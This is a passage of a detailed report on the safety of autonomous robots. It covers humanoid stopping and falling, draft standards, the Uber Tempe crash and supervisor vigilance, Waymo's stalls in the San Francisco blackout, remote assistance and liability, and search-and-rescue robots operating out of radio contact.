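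On five new recordings from the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states but also classed 30.0% of the safe ones as unsafe. In simulation, increasing the friction between the feet and the floor reduced the share of unsafe states it recognised from 88.8% to 74.7%, because feet that cannot slip are more likely to trip the robot when it brakes.

Sun and colleagues argue that the monitor can satisfy SIL 2, a safety integrity level that roughly corresponds to PL d, because at its most cautious setting it recognised over 99% of unsafe states in simulation. At that setting it also rejected 38% of safe states. The argument also confuses the share of unsafe states recognised with the rate of dangerous failures per hour. For a machine in frequent use, SIL 2 means fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. A monitor that encountered one unsafe state an hour and missed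 1% of them would make a dangerous mistake about every 100 hours. Not every such mistake would hurt someone, but that rate is 10,000 times the SIL 2 limit. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, are more careful, writing that it can reduce the remaining risk but does not by itself provide the failure rate that certification requires.

### Falling on purpose

When a stop is likely to fail, the robot can try to fall less dangerously. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses between stopping and a softer fall. One estimator predicts how likely the stopping routine is to succeed, and another uses the robot's posture and movement to estimate how close it is to falling. The robot tries to stop only if both estimates have been good for the last five control steps, a tenth of a second. Otherwise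 it switches its joints to damping, so they resist movement like shock absorbers as it falls.

The stopping routine worked from 96.4% of almost 180,000 simulated starting positions, which the researchers took from recordings of human movement. Success stayed above 94% at speeds below two metres per second and dropped off between two and three. The researchers tested the choice itself on 16,161 other simulated stops:

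| | The stop would have succeeded | The stop would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| The system allows the stop | 13,873 | 31 |
| The system chooses to fall | 1,491 | 766 |

The system wrongly approved only 31 of the 797 stops that would have failed, but it also made the robot fall 1,491 times when it could have stayed on its feet. A robot that always tried to stop would have fallen 797 times in this test, compared with 2,288 times for one that used the system. On these figures, the system reduces total harm only if a damped fall does less than about a third of the harm of a failed stop. Long and colleagues did not measure how the two compare. They describe their falling method as deliberately simple and expect others to replace it with a better one.

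The researchers also stopped a real G1 150 times. It failed in 28 of 30 stops from the movement their estimator rated hardest, which supports the estimator, and in 3 of 30 from the one it rated easiest, which is a poor result for easy stops. However, they did not record the robot's posture and inferred the falls from the estimators' own readings, so the test is less independent than it looks.

According to Ding and colleagues, other research on controlled falls has mostly tried to keep the robot upright or protect it from damage, not to meet the requirements for a certified safety stop. A fall that protects the robot may also endanger a person beside it. A 90-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops 70 centimetres releases about 620 joules. Damping can absorb some of that energy, and a robot could perhaps choose which way to fall, but in a crowd there may be no clear space in any direction.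 Protecting people therefore includes leaving space for the robot to fall, just as it includes leaving stopping distance for the arm.

### Staying on wheels

A manufacturer can avoid most of this by putting the arms and upper body on a wide base with at least three wheels. If the power fails, brakes hold the wheels and the robot stays upright, so engineers can again use a category 0 stop, with contactors whose failures they can count. Two wheels are not enough, because a robot that balances on them also falls without power.

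A robot with a wide base can still tip over if it brakes too hard. Suppose its centre of mass is 80 centimetres above the floor and 20 centimetres behind its front wheels. It starts to tip forwards if it brakes harder than about 2.5 metres per second squared, so from one metre per second it needs at least 20 centimetres to stop. Raising a heavy load increases that distance. Engineers can calculate these limits in advance and restrict the robot's speed to match, which nobody can yet do as confidently for a robot in mid-step. The main drawback of a wide-based robot is that it cannot climb stairs and may not fit through a cluttered room. A wide base also doesn't prevent a cup of tea the robot is carrying from spilling.

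In many factories with level floors, the extra reach of legs probably doesn't justify giving up a stop that works without software.

### A draft standard for robots that balance

No standard existed for balancing robots in industry when members of ISO proposed one. According to the proposal, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial workplaces. ISO is also preparing a standard for other industrial mobile robots, but the draft excludes machines that need active balancing.

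The new standard, ISO 25785-1 *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It therefore applies to balancing robots on wheels as well as those on two or four legs. Its scope contradicts the fail-passive assumption, so the standard should at least require manufacturers to assess a fall as a hazard rather than rely on cutting power to make the robot safe.

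The text was a working draft in June 2025, according to ISO. By June 2026 it had become a committee draft, and national standards bodies were commenting on it. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version that experts began preparing in January 2026. ISO has not announced a publication date, but the draft still has to pass at least one formal vote by the national bodies, so it probably won't be published until well into 2027. A planned second part, for companies that integrate the robots into a workplace, will be published separately.

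Even when finished, the standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It will not cover robots in homes or robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. It will also not cover a humanoid that walks among visitors in an amusement park, although the robot could fall and injure a child.

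## When fewer people watch, or none

The technician in charge of the arm with the castings does four jobs. She notices trouble, such as a grinding noise from the gripper, and interprets it, perhaps as a worn bearing. She takes over by stopping the arm and locking out its power. If someone gets hurt, she or her employer is accountable. A company that runs a robot without such a person has to reassign each job separately, and it may find a good replacement for one and a poor one for another.

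| Job | Factory cell | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing trouble | The technician, helped by devices such as the light curtain | The car's software |
| Interpreting it | The technician | The software, or a remote assistant if the software asks |
| Taking over | The technician, who stops the arm | The software, or a crew that comes to collect the car |
| Answering for the result | Usually the employer | Depends on the country and the kind of claim |

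### A watcher in the driver's seat

Developers often first test a self-driving car with a person on board who can take over. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a timeline based on the car's data and video of the operator.

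| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and holds back the brakes for one second | Still looking down |
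| 1.0 | The brakes are still off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The software disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Hits the woman at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software misinterpreted their data. Each time it changed her label, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It also could not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross.

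Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard again and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. Braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared from the moment the system predicted the collision would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph, assuming the brakes responded instantly.

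The operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start responding, and could probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe.

Uber had removed two other protections. It had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's. About five months before the crash, it had also gone from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Safety in an emergency therefore depended on the remaining operator, who was leaving the driving to the software. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

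When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed the delay, switched Volvo's system back on and put a second person in each car. It had also installed a camera that sounds a chime if the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

### Why good automation is hard to watch

The operator broke a clear rule against using a phone. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken the same rule, even though managers rarely checked the videos and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem.

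Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied control rooms in process plants, where operators watch an automatic system and take over when it fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she wrote, citing vigilance experiments, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for much more than half an hour when very little happens. Improving the automation makes watching harder because even less happens.

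The operator also gets less practice. Bainbridge pointed out that a skilled manual operator may be a beginner again after a long period of monitoring. But operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, and they then need more skill than in normal running, as well as an up-to-date picture of the situation. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, while a safety driver who looks up from a phone has about a second.

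Bainbridge considered several remedies. An alarm can monitor the process, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Regular practice at manual control helps keep operators' skills from fading. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would be adequate, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

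Later research mostly supports her. The NTSB reviewed studies of simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and reported that people are worse at detecting failures in a system that rarely fails. It had also found inattention and overreliance on automation in two crashes of partly automated cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. Strauch's later review, also called *Ironies of Automation*, describes the problems as "still unresolved". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates them and applies the idea to human factors research itself.

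In the Tempe crash, the car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes and the operator had chosen to watch a video, so the half-hour limit does not explain the crash by itself. A camera that tracks the operator's eyes can detect when she is looking away from the road, but it can't tell whether someone who is looking at the road is thinking about it.

Accidents do not necessarily increase when the operator becomes worse at catching mistakes. Suppose that one car makes a dangerous mistake every hour and its operator catches 90% of them, while a much better car makes one every 1,000 hours and its bored operator catches only half. Over 2,000 hours, the first operator misses 200 mistakes and the second misses one. The better car is far safer even with a less attentive operator, but its developer cannot claim that the operator still catches 90% of mistakes.

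### The San Francisco power cut

A driverless taxi has no safety driver whose attention could lapse. Its software detects problems and sends a request to a remote assistant when its confidence is low. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it can go, and waits at the junction for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

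Most of the times below come from Waymo (2026), the company's answers to questions from the California Public Utilities Commission. The mayor's text message comes from Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first lights went dark, and the cars coped |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo began calling cars back because its own facilities had lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rose far above normal, and answers slowed down |
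| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspended its service |

Waymo does not explain why requests jumped after the traffic lights had been out for five hours. The sun was setting around then, which may have made the junctions harder to interpret.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, under the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so most crossings probably involved no long wait.

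A small share of failures caused serious trouble. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a city hearing, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is probably the number of stops rather than cars.

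Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Waymo's account suggests that the cars' mobile connection worked but there were too few people to answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that experts at first suspected a lost connection. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025).

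No regulator appears to have published its own findings on the cause. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff approved an expansion of Waymo's service after asking the company how it would protect riders during disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks. Staff replied that the cars' ability to operate safely on public roads was a matter for the DMV.

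### Twenty helpers and a thousand cars

The numbers in this example are invented because Waymo declined to say, at the city hearing in March 2026, how many remote assistants it has for each car. In January, it had also withheld the number of stalled cars as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), but it published those figures three weeks later.

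Suppose 20 helpers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 40 a minute. If 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, about 17 requests arrive per minute. On average, about eight helpers are busy, so a car seldom has to wait.

Then the power fails, and each car has a question after every three minutes of driving. At first, the cars send 333 requests a minute, more than eight times what the helpers can answer. The queue does not grow forever, because a waiting car asks nothing new. It settles when the number of cars still moving, M, produces only as many requests as the helpers can answer:

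M / 3 = 40, so M = 120

The other 880 cars are stopped. The helpers answer 40 cars a minute, so each car waits about 880 / 40 = 22 minutes, drives for three minutes, and stops again.

The service becomes overloaded suddenly as requests increase. These helpers can keep up as long as each car needs help no more than once every 25 minutes. If each car needs help every 20 minutes, about 200 cars will be waiting at any moment, for five minutes each. A company could run such a service for years without discovering how close it is to the limit.

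Average demand is a poor guide because the cars' requests for help are not always independent. On a normal day they nearly are, since a badly parked van on one street has nothing to do with roadworks on another. But in a power cut, hundreds of cars need help with the same problem at once. Engineers also allow for such common causes in the factory stop.

The event that creates the questions can also reduce the help available. Waymo's facilities lost power too, traffic jams can slow the crews who retrieve cars, and dispatchers need answers from the same company. Koopman called the power cut a preview of what would happen in an earthquake. An earthquake could also cut the radio links. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that the power cut was "not an edge case", because California often loses power. She also wants rules on how robotaxi companies use remote assistance,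 according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

Answering 333 requests a minute would take about 167 helpers, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. It is cheaper to reduce the number of requests. If the cars requested help at only one in ten dead traffic lights, the 20 helpers could handle the resulting 33 requests a minute. Similarly, Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces their requests. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase.

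### Asking too often and too seldom

A car that asks for help less often has to rely more on its own judgement. Suppose the car misjudges one in every 1,000 crossings of dark junctions. Over 7,000 crossings, it would drive off at the wrong moment seven times if it never asked for help, while asking every time would give the helpers 58 hours of work, or nearly three hours each for 20 people.

One compromise is to ask the helpers only about the 10% of crossings where the car is least certain. That makes 700 requests, or less than 18 minutes' work for the 20 helpers. But it prevents the seven mistakes only if they fall within that 10%, so the car's uncertainty has to predict its errors well.

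Helpers also make mistakes, as the remote agent did with the school bus in Austin. Bainbridge's point about control rooms applies here, since a helper who joins a scene for 30 seconds knows little about what happened before. Helpers are also under pressure to answer faster when hundreds of cars are in the queue.

Which error is worse depends on the situation. Waiting ten minutes does little harm at the edge of a flooded road, but it could kill someone if the robot is blocking an ambulance. A developer who requires the same level of certainty in every situation will get some of them wrong.

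### Remote operators in the home

Sinha and colleagues suggest that models that can use words might ask people questions when uncertain, so a household robot could ask its owner. This would work for the lamp with the hidden cord, but a robot that did 50 jobs a day and asked twice during each would interrupt its owner 100 times. Many owners would probably start saying yes without listening, like the operators who filled in logs without noticing the numbers.

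The robot's maker can provide a person instead. 1X sells a home humanoid called NEO that is about 60–70% autonomous, and a person in California wearing a virtual-reality headset does the rest, according to an article by a product liability lawyer on Mondaq. The article gives no source for the percentage and does not say whether it refers to time, jobs or movements, so it is at best a rough indication.

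If the figures do refer to time, remote operation takes a lot of labour. A robot that worked two hours a day would need an operator for 36 to 48 minutes of it. Ten thousand such robots would need 750 to 1,000 operators on eight-hour shifts. Per hour of work, each robot would need 36 to 48 times as much operator time as a car that needs an operator for one 30-second question an hour.

Having a person steer the robot has safety advantages. The operator has to pay attention, so the boredom that Bainbridge described is less of a problem. The operator also knows, without being given a rule, that a one-year-old shouldn't have a whole blueberry. These advantages last only while the operator is connected, and the robot still has to behave safely the rest of the time.

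The drawback is that a stranger can see into the home. Sinha and colleagues warn that household robots have constant access to intimate spaces, and mention a robot vacuum cleaner that recorded a woman on the toilet in 2020. The buyer of a NEO may have accepted this, but visitors and children have not. In Illinois, a company needs written consent before it collects biometric identifiers, and the Mondaq article puts the damages at $1,000 to $5,000 per violation.

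Blurring the people in the picture would protect their privacy, but it could also hide the toddler's hand reaching for the mug. Switching the camera off in bathrooms and bedrooms would leave the robot without help in the rooms where a frail resident may be most likely to fall. A maker can reduce this conflict by letting owners decide when an operator may connect, but then the robot can get help only at those times.

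### A supervisor required by law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 applies from 20 January 2027 and includes rules for autonomous mobile machinery. These are machines, such as driverless tractors or warehouse trucks, that move around and carry out their essential safety functions without constant input from an operator. Cars that need road-vehicle approval fall under other laws.

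Where relevant, the manufacturer has to provide a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor. It must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of where the machine is and what it is doing, and alert them to any unforeseen or dangerous situation that requires intervention. The supervisor may use the function only to stop or start the machine, or to move it to a safe position and state. The machine must not operate unless the function is active.

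The regulation thus relies mostly on the machine to detect problems, which makes sense given Bainbridge's argument. But it is hard to guarantee that a machine will send an alert about an unforeseen danger. Waymo's cars sent no alert about the school buses they wrongly passed, because the software had not detected a problem.

The rule that an unsupervised machine must not operate also works best where stopping is harmless, as with a tractor that can wait in a field until its connection returns. The regulation does not set how many machines one person may supervise, so a manufacturer or operator still has to do a calculation like the one for the 20 helpers, using the worst hour rather than the average.

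### Who answers for the result

After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, had criticised both Uber and the operator. If the driver's seat had been empty, any prosecution would have had to be against the company.

People who are injured can still seek compensation without anyone having committed a crime. Suppose that the household robot spills its tea on the two-year-old. In the United States, the Mondaq article explains, the family could make three kinds of claim against a manufacturer:

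- The design was defective, for example because the robot carries hot drinks past small children.
- This particular robot was defective, for example because a sensor in its gripper had failed.
- The manufacturer did not warn the family properly, for example about the robot's difficulty in telling a child from an adult.

A broken sensor is the simplest case, although several companies may have supplied the parts. A design claim is harder when the robot runs a learned policy, because nobody can point to a faulty instruction. The lawyer adds that the robot may keep learning after the sale, so that it no longer behaves as it did when the manufacturer shipped it. This is a problem for robots that keep learning, but many learned policies change only when the developer installs an update, so the version running at the time of the incident is fixed evidence. The lawyer expects failure to warn to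 be the easiest claim to bring at first.

The manufacturer could respond that the owner gave an unclear order or should have been watching. That argument has some force in a factory, where the employer has trained the technician and told her what to watch for. It is weaker against a parent who bought the robot so they wouldn't have to carry the tea themselves.

To win, the family would need the robot's logs, its sensor data and the exact version of its software, most of which the manufacturer probably holds. A new EU directive on product liability is meant to address this. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and can make a manufacturer liable for a defect that an update introduces. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the injured person shows that one is likely and the technology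 is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

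## Search-and-rescue robots that lose contact

In the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars waited for their remote helpers, and most eventually drove on. A robot deep in a collapsed building may never get an answer, because concrete and steel block its radio signal until its operator can't see through its cameras or steer it. Nobody can walk in to fetch it either. The robot then has to do all of a supervisor's jobs itself, except being accountable for the result.

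A rule like the EU's against unsupervised machinery would make a search-and-rescue robot stop at the first thick wall that cut off contact with its supervisor. The stopped robot might then block the passage for any robot or rescuer behind it.

### Lost by radio and lost by cable

Popular Science's *These robots are DARPA’s hope for the future of cave warfare* points out that engineers built most robot technology for open air, where radio signals travel freely. Underground, the signal fades within a few bends. A cable can carry the signal through any amount of concrete, but the robot has to drag it round every corner and over every sharp edge.

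Operators have lost robots through both radio and cable failures. At the World Trade Center in 2001, a radio-controlled robot lost its signal in the rubble, and the team could not recover the robot. In October 2011, the Japanese robot Quince climbed through the building of reactor 2 at Fukushima to measure radiation. It trailed a communication cable because the walls blocked radio. On the way back, the cable failed on the third floor, and the operators had to abandon the robot. Its successors could pass signals to each other by radio, so if one robot's cable broke, a second robot could restore contact with it.

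Losing contact is only one way these robots fail. In *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (2005), the roboticists Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy combined ten studies of ground robots in rescue and military work. The robots averaged only 6 to 20 hours between failures. The main cause was the control system in one study (54% of failures) and the tracks, wheels and other moving parts in another (50%). Short radio range and too little bandwidth for video were also common problems. In *Disaster Robotics* (2014), Murphy attributes roughly half of the failures at real disasters to human error.

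If failures occur at random, a robot that averages 6 hours between them has about a 15% chance of failing during a one-hour mission, and one that averages 20 hours has about a 5% chance. The emergency stop in the factory cell had a calculated 136 million hours between dangerous failures. That figure isn't directly comparable, because most of the rescue robots' failures put nobody in immediate danger. But when a robot holds the only record of a casualty's location, even a breakdown of that kind can lead to the casualty's death.

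These robots are more than 20 years old, and newer ones are probably more reliable. Autonomy should also prevent some operator errors, such as driving off a ledge that the camera didn't show, but it cannot prevent mistakes by the people who designed the robot or chose to send it in.

### Getting out alone

After losing contact, the robot first has to work out where it is. Satellite signals don't reach underground, so it estimates its movement from its wheels or legs, its motion sensors and the way the walls shift in its camera and lidar data. Small errors accumulate. If its heading is wrong by one degree, it will be about five metres off after travelling 300 metres in a straight line. Wheels spinning in mud add to the error because the robot records distance it has not covered.

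The robot reduces errors in its estimated position by building a map as it moves. When it recognises a place it has already visited, it can correct both its position and the map. Smoke and dust hide the landmarks it needs, and two stretches of tunnel may look so alike that it joins them on the map by mistake.

Next, the robot has to judge whether the ground will hold it. Lidar measures the shape of a surface but not its strength, so a loose slab and a solid floor can look identical. A legged robot can test a foothold by gradually putting weight on it, but this may shift the rubble.

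The robot then chooses a route by weighing distance against the chance of falling or getting stuck, and against what it might find. If the return journey could use 30% more energy than the outward one, and the robot keeps a tenth of its battery in reserve, it has to turn back after using about 39% of its charge. If it finds a casualty before then, it may need to turn back at once, because rescuers can't act on the discovery until the robot is back in contact.

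Retracing the outward path is a sensible default because the robot has already got through once, though it fails if the roof has since collapsed. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a mine-inspection drone that has to retrace its path and land safely after a failure such as a lost signal. The drone's engineers combined a hazard analysis with laboratory experiments and simulated mines. The hazards included flying too close to a surface and hitting equipment, and the worst outcome was a fire or explosion. A landing that would be safe in a field could therefore be dangerous in a mine with flammable gas.

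### Contests with the radio turned down

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has tested these abilities in public contests. The Fukushima nuclear disaster prompted its Robotics Challenge, which ended in 2015, and the organisers degraded the robots' communications to imitate such a crisis, according to Motherboard. Defense One (2015) reported that once the robots were indoors, their teams received updates only every 30 seconds. That made joystick steering impractical.

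One response was to give the robot larger tasks. Seth Teller of MIT told Communications of the ACM that his team's robot had needed separate commands to locate a drill, walk to the table and grab the drill. Later, a single command covered the whole job, so the robot could carry on if the link dropped halfway through.

The Subterranean Challenge that followed sent robots into tunnels, underground city spaces and caves. In the 2019 tunnel round, teams of robots searched research mines for an hour at a time, travelling through mud and water. VentureBeat's *Carnegie Mellon and Oregon State team wins first leg* (2019) reports that Team Explorer, from those two universities, found 25 objects in its two best runs, 14 more than any other team, and located one backpack to within 20 centimetres of its actual position.

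Eight teams reached the final in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021. Each had an hour to find 40 objects, such as backpacks, phones and dummies representing survivors, and only one person per team could direct the robots. A team earned a point for naming an object correctly and reporting its location to within five metres. After a robot had travelled 300 metres, a heading error of one degree could put the reported location more than five metres off, too far to earn the point.

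CERBERUS, a team from several universities and companies that used walking and flying robots, scored 23 points. An Australian team got the same score, but CERBERUS reached it sooner and won the $2 million prize. Both teams missed 17 of the 40 objects, even though they had spent three years preparing for the course.

The score does not measure how much of the work the robots did out of contact. Several teams' robots dropped small radio relays behind them to extend the link, and explored on their own beyond it. Teams earned no points for an object found there until the report reached the base station. In a parallel contest in simulation, software controlled the robots without human help, but simulation does not reproduce the wear that real rubble causes to motors.

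### Robots that assess casualties

DARPA's next contest, the Triage Challenge, ran from 2023 to November 2026. Triage means sorting casualties by how urgently they need care. Robots and drones examine people from a distance, and medics use the results to decide whom to reach first. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) set the task in the first minutes of a disaster with too many casualties for responders to assess each one promptly. Teams received only general information about the setting beforehand, such as that an earthquake had collapsed a building.

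According to DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*, 13 of the 33 runs in the 2024 event scored zero. In 2025, the organisers added darkness, rough terrain, moving obstacles and degraded sensing. The leading team that year scored 536 on one course but 192 on the night course. Some weaker teams did better at night, so darkness alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

To reach the last stage of the 2026 final, where they worked alongside medics, robots had to pass separate tests at full autonomy, including finding casualties and identifying severe injuries within five minutes. According to DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*, half of the score in the last stage depended on how quickly and accurately the machines found and classified casualties, another 20% on how many severely injured people the medics treated in time, and the rest on decisions about evacuation.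 None of these criteria covered harm that a robot did to a casualty. DARPA handled safety separately by requiring teams to demonstrate safety measures before they could enter.

RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won the $1.5 million prize on 13 November. Its drones and robot dogs carry cameras, radar and microphones, and their findings appear as coloured pins on the medics' tablets (Herschbach, 2026, *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage*). A camera estimates heart rate from tiny changes in the colour of a face, according to *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA*, UA.News' summary of an Ars Technica report.

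RoboScout and its medics found every casualty, whereas medics without robots found about half. The team also detected three people who had seemed stable but were deteriorating from internal bleeding. These results are strong evidence that robots help medics search, but weaker evidence about diagnosis, because the casualties were actors and manikins. DARPA's programme manager, Jeremy Pamplin, said that the teams had trained their models mostly in simulated conditions and still had to check them on data from real trauma patients.

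People steered RoboScout's machines by hand for almost 40% of each run. DARPA gave a 15-point bonus to teams whose machines ran autonomously at least 60% of the time, so the team may have used about as much manual control as it could without losing the bonus. This manual control made the team's result depend on a working link. The medics' tablets also need a link to receive the pins that direct medics to casualties.

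Outside the contests, the US Department of Homeland Security brought first responders to El Paso to assess a robot dog together with mobile radio networks, according to an October 2026 item on Newsroom America. Each radio in such a network can relay messages for the others, so the link can reach further into a building. UNITED24 Media's *5 Robots That Help Save Your Life After a Russian Strike* reports that rescuers in Ukraine use robots to fight fires and clear rubble after Russian strikes.

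Some machines are also starting to move people. *Aerial Drones Appear To Be Picking Up Wounded Off The Battlefield* (Newdick, 2026) describes footage that seems to show a six-rotor drone lifting a wounded Ukrainian soldier out of danger, which would be a world first. In November, the US Army tested ground vehicles in Hawaii that could carry supplies or a casualty. Such vehicles could help a lot, since moving one wounded soldier can take four others, but evaluators saw some that lacked mobility or were top-heavy, according to MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements*.

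### A slab, a casualty and two ways out

When a robot stops needlessly, a factory loses a few minutes, but at a disaster site the same delay can kill a bleeding casualty. The people at risk also differ. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous places, predicts that the risk of harm will fall mainly on workers, who can be trained and can keep their distance. A trapped casualty can't move away from a robot, and an unconscious one can't accept or refuse its help.

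Suppose a robot out of radio contact finds a person under a leaning slab. It can squeeze past the slab and report in 5 minutes, or go back the way it came and report in 25. Squeezing past might bring the slab down or leave the robot stuck. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| What happens | Probability | Survival if the casualty is bleeding badly | Survival if the casualty is stable |
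|---|---|---|---|
| Short way: the robot gets through | 86% | 80% | 90% |
| Short way: it gets stuck, and rescuers find the casualty much later | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Short way: the slab falls and kills the casualty | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Long way: the robot reports after 25 minutes | 100% | 60% | 88% |

For the bleeding casualty, the short way gives:

0.86 × 80% + 0.10 × 20% = 70.8%

For a casualty who is bleeding severely, the short way gives a better chance of survival than the long way's 60%, even with a 4% chance that the robot kills the casualty. For a stable casualty, the short way gives 83.4% and the long way 88%, so the robot should go back, although the slab and the robot are the same. If the robot can't tell which kind of casualty it has found, the short way is better only when the chance of severe bleeding is above about 30%. An error in triage can therefore lead the robot to choose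 the wrong route.

A radio relay could also change the answer. Suppose the bleeding casualty's chance of survival falls by one percentage point a minute. If the robot had dropped a relay nearby and could regain contact in 8 minutes by going back, the chance of survival would be 77%, and going back would be the better choice. With these figures, that holds whenever going back takes less than about 14 minutes.

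The calculation treats all deaths as equally bad. Many people would consider it worse for a robot to crush someone than for help to arrive too late, but the long way would be preferable for the bleeding casualty only if a death under the slab counted as nearly four times as bad as any other. The weakest input is the 4% chance that the slab falls, because nobody can measure that chance for a particular slab without risking bringing it down, whereas an engineer can measure how long brakes take to stop an arm.

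### Who decides near a casualty

Joshua Gaus, an engineer on the RoboScout team, argues for dividing the work between robots and people. Casualties may be half-buried in rubble, hidden by leaves or missing a limb, and humans are good at recognising such cases. He told the University of Maryland that robots will miss whatever was not in their training data. On this view, a drone should provide the overall picture and people should make the judgements that depend on unusual details. Under DARPA's rules, robots similarly pick out urgent casualties for medical staff to examine by hand.

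Others stress the danger of delay. DARPA (2026) sums up the case for its Triage Challenge as "Time Saved = Lives Saved". Tucker (2026) reports in *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* that Derek Paley, who leads RoboScout, says some patients will live if a medic reaches them within 10 minutes and die otherwise. In a trial Tucker watched in Virginia, the robots used the 10 minutes before the medics entered to find and photograph casualties in a staged 13-vehicle crash. Elenberg, who works on another team's drones and ground robots, says in eWeek's *Inside DARPA's High-Stakes Challenge to Build Life-Saving Robots* that there are not enough responders for such incidents. Requiring a person to make every decision would leave some casualties waiting for that person.

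The two positions agree on most of what robots do today. A robot that only looks and reports can do little damage, and waiting for permission to look would waste time. They conflict when a robot out of contact would have to touch a casualty or disturb the debris. The conflict will matter more if DARPA gets the "medicbots" it began seeking in May 2026, which would drag the wounded to safety, inject drugs and splint broken limbs (Peck, 2026, *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties*).

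Rescuers could make part of the decision before the robot goes in. The 2021 white paper recommends defining each mission in advance, including the hazards expected at the site. An incident commander might allow the robot to push past loose debris in empty passages but forbid it to move anything within two metres of a person. This keeps a human in charge of the trade-off without a radio link. However, the rule would be wrong for the bleeding casualty under the slab, and it works only if the robot detects the person, who may be half-buried.

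## Checking the robot's actions while it runs

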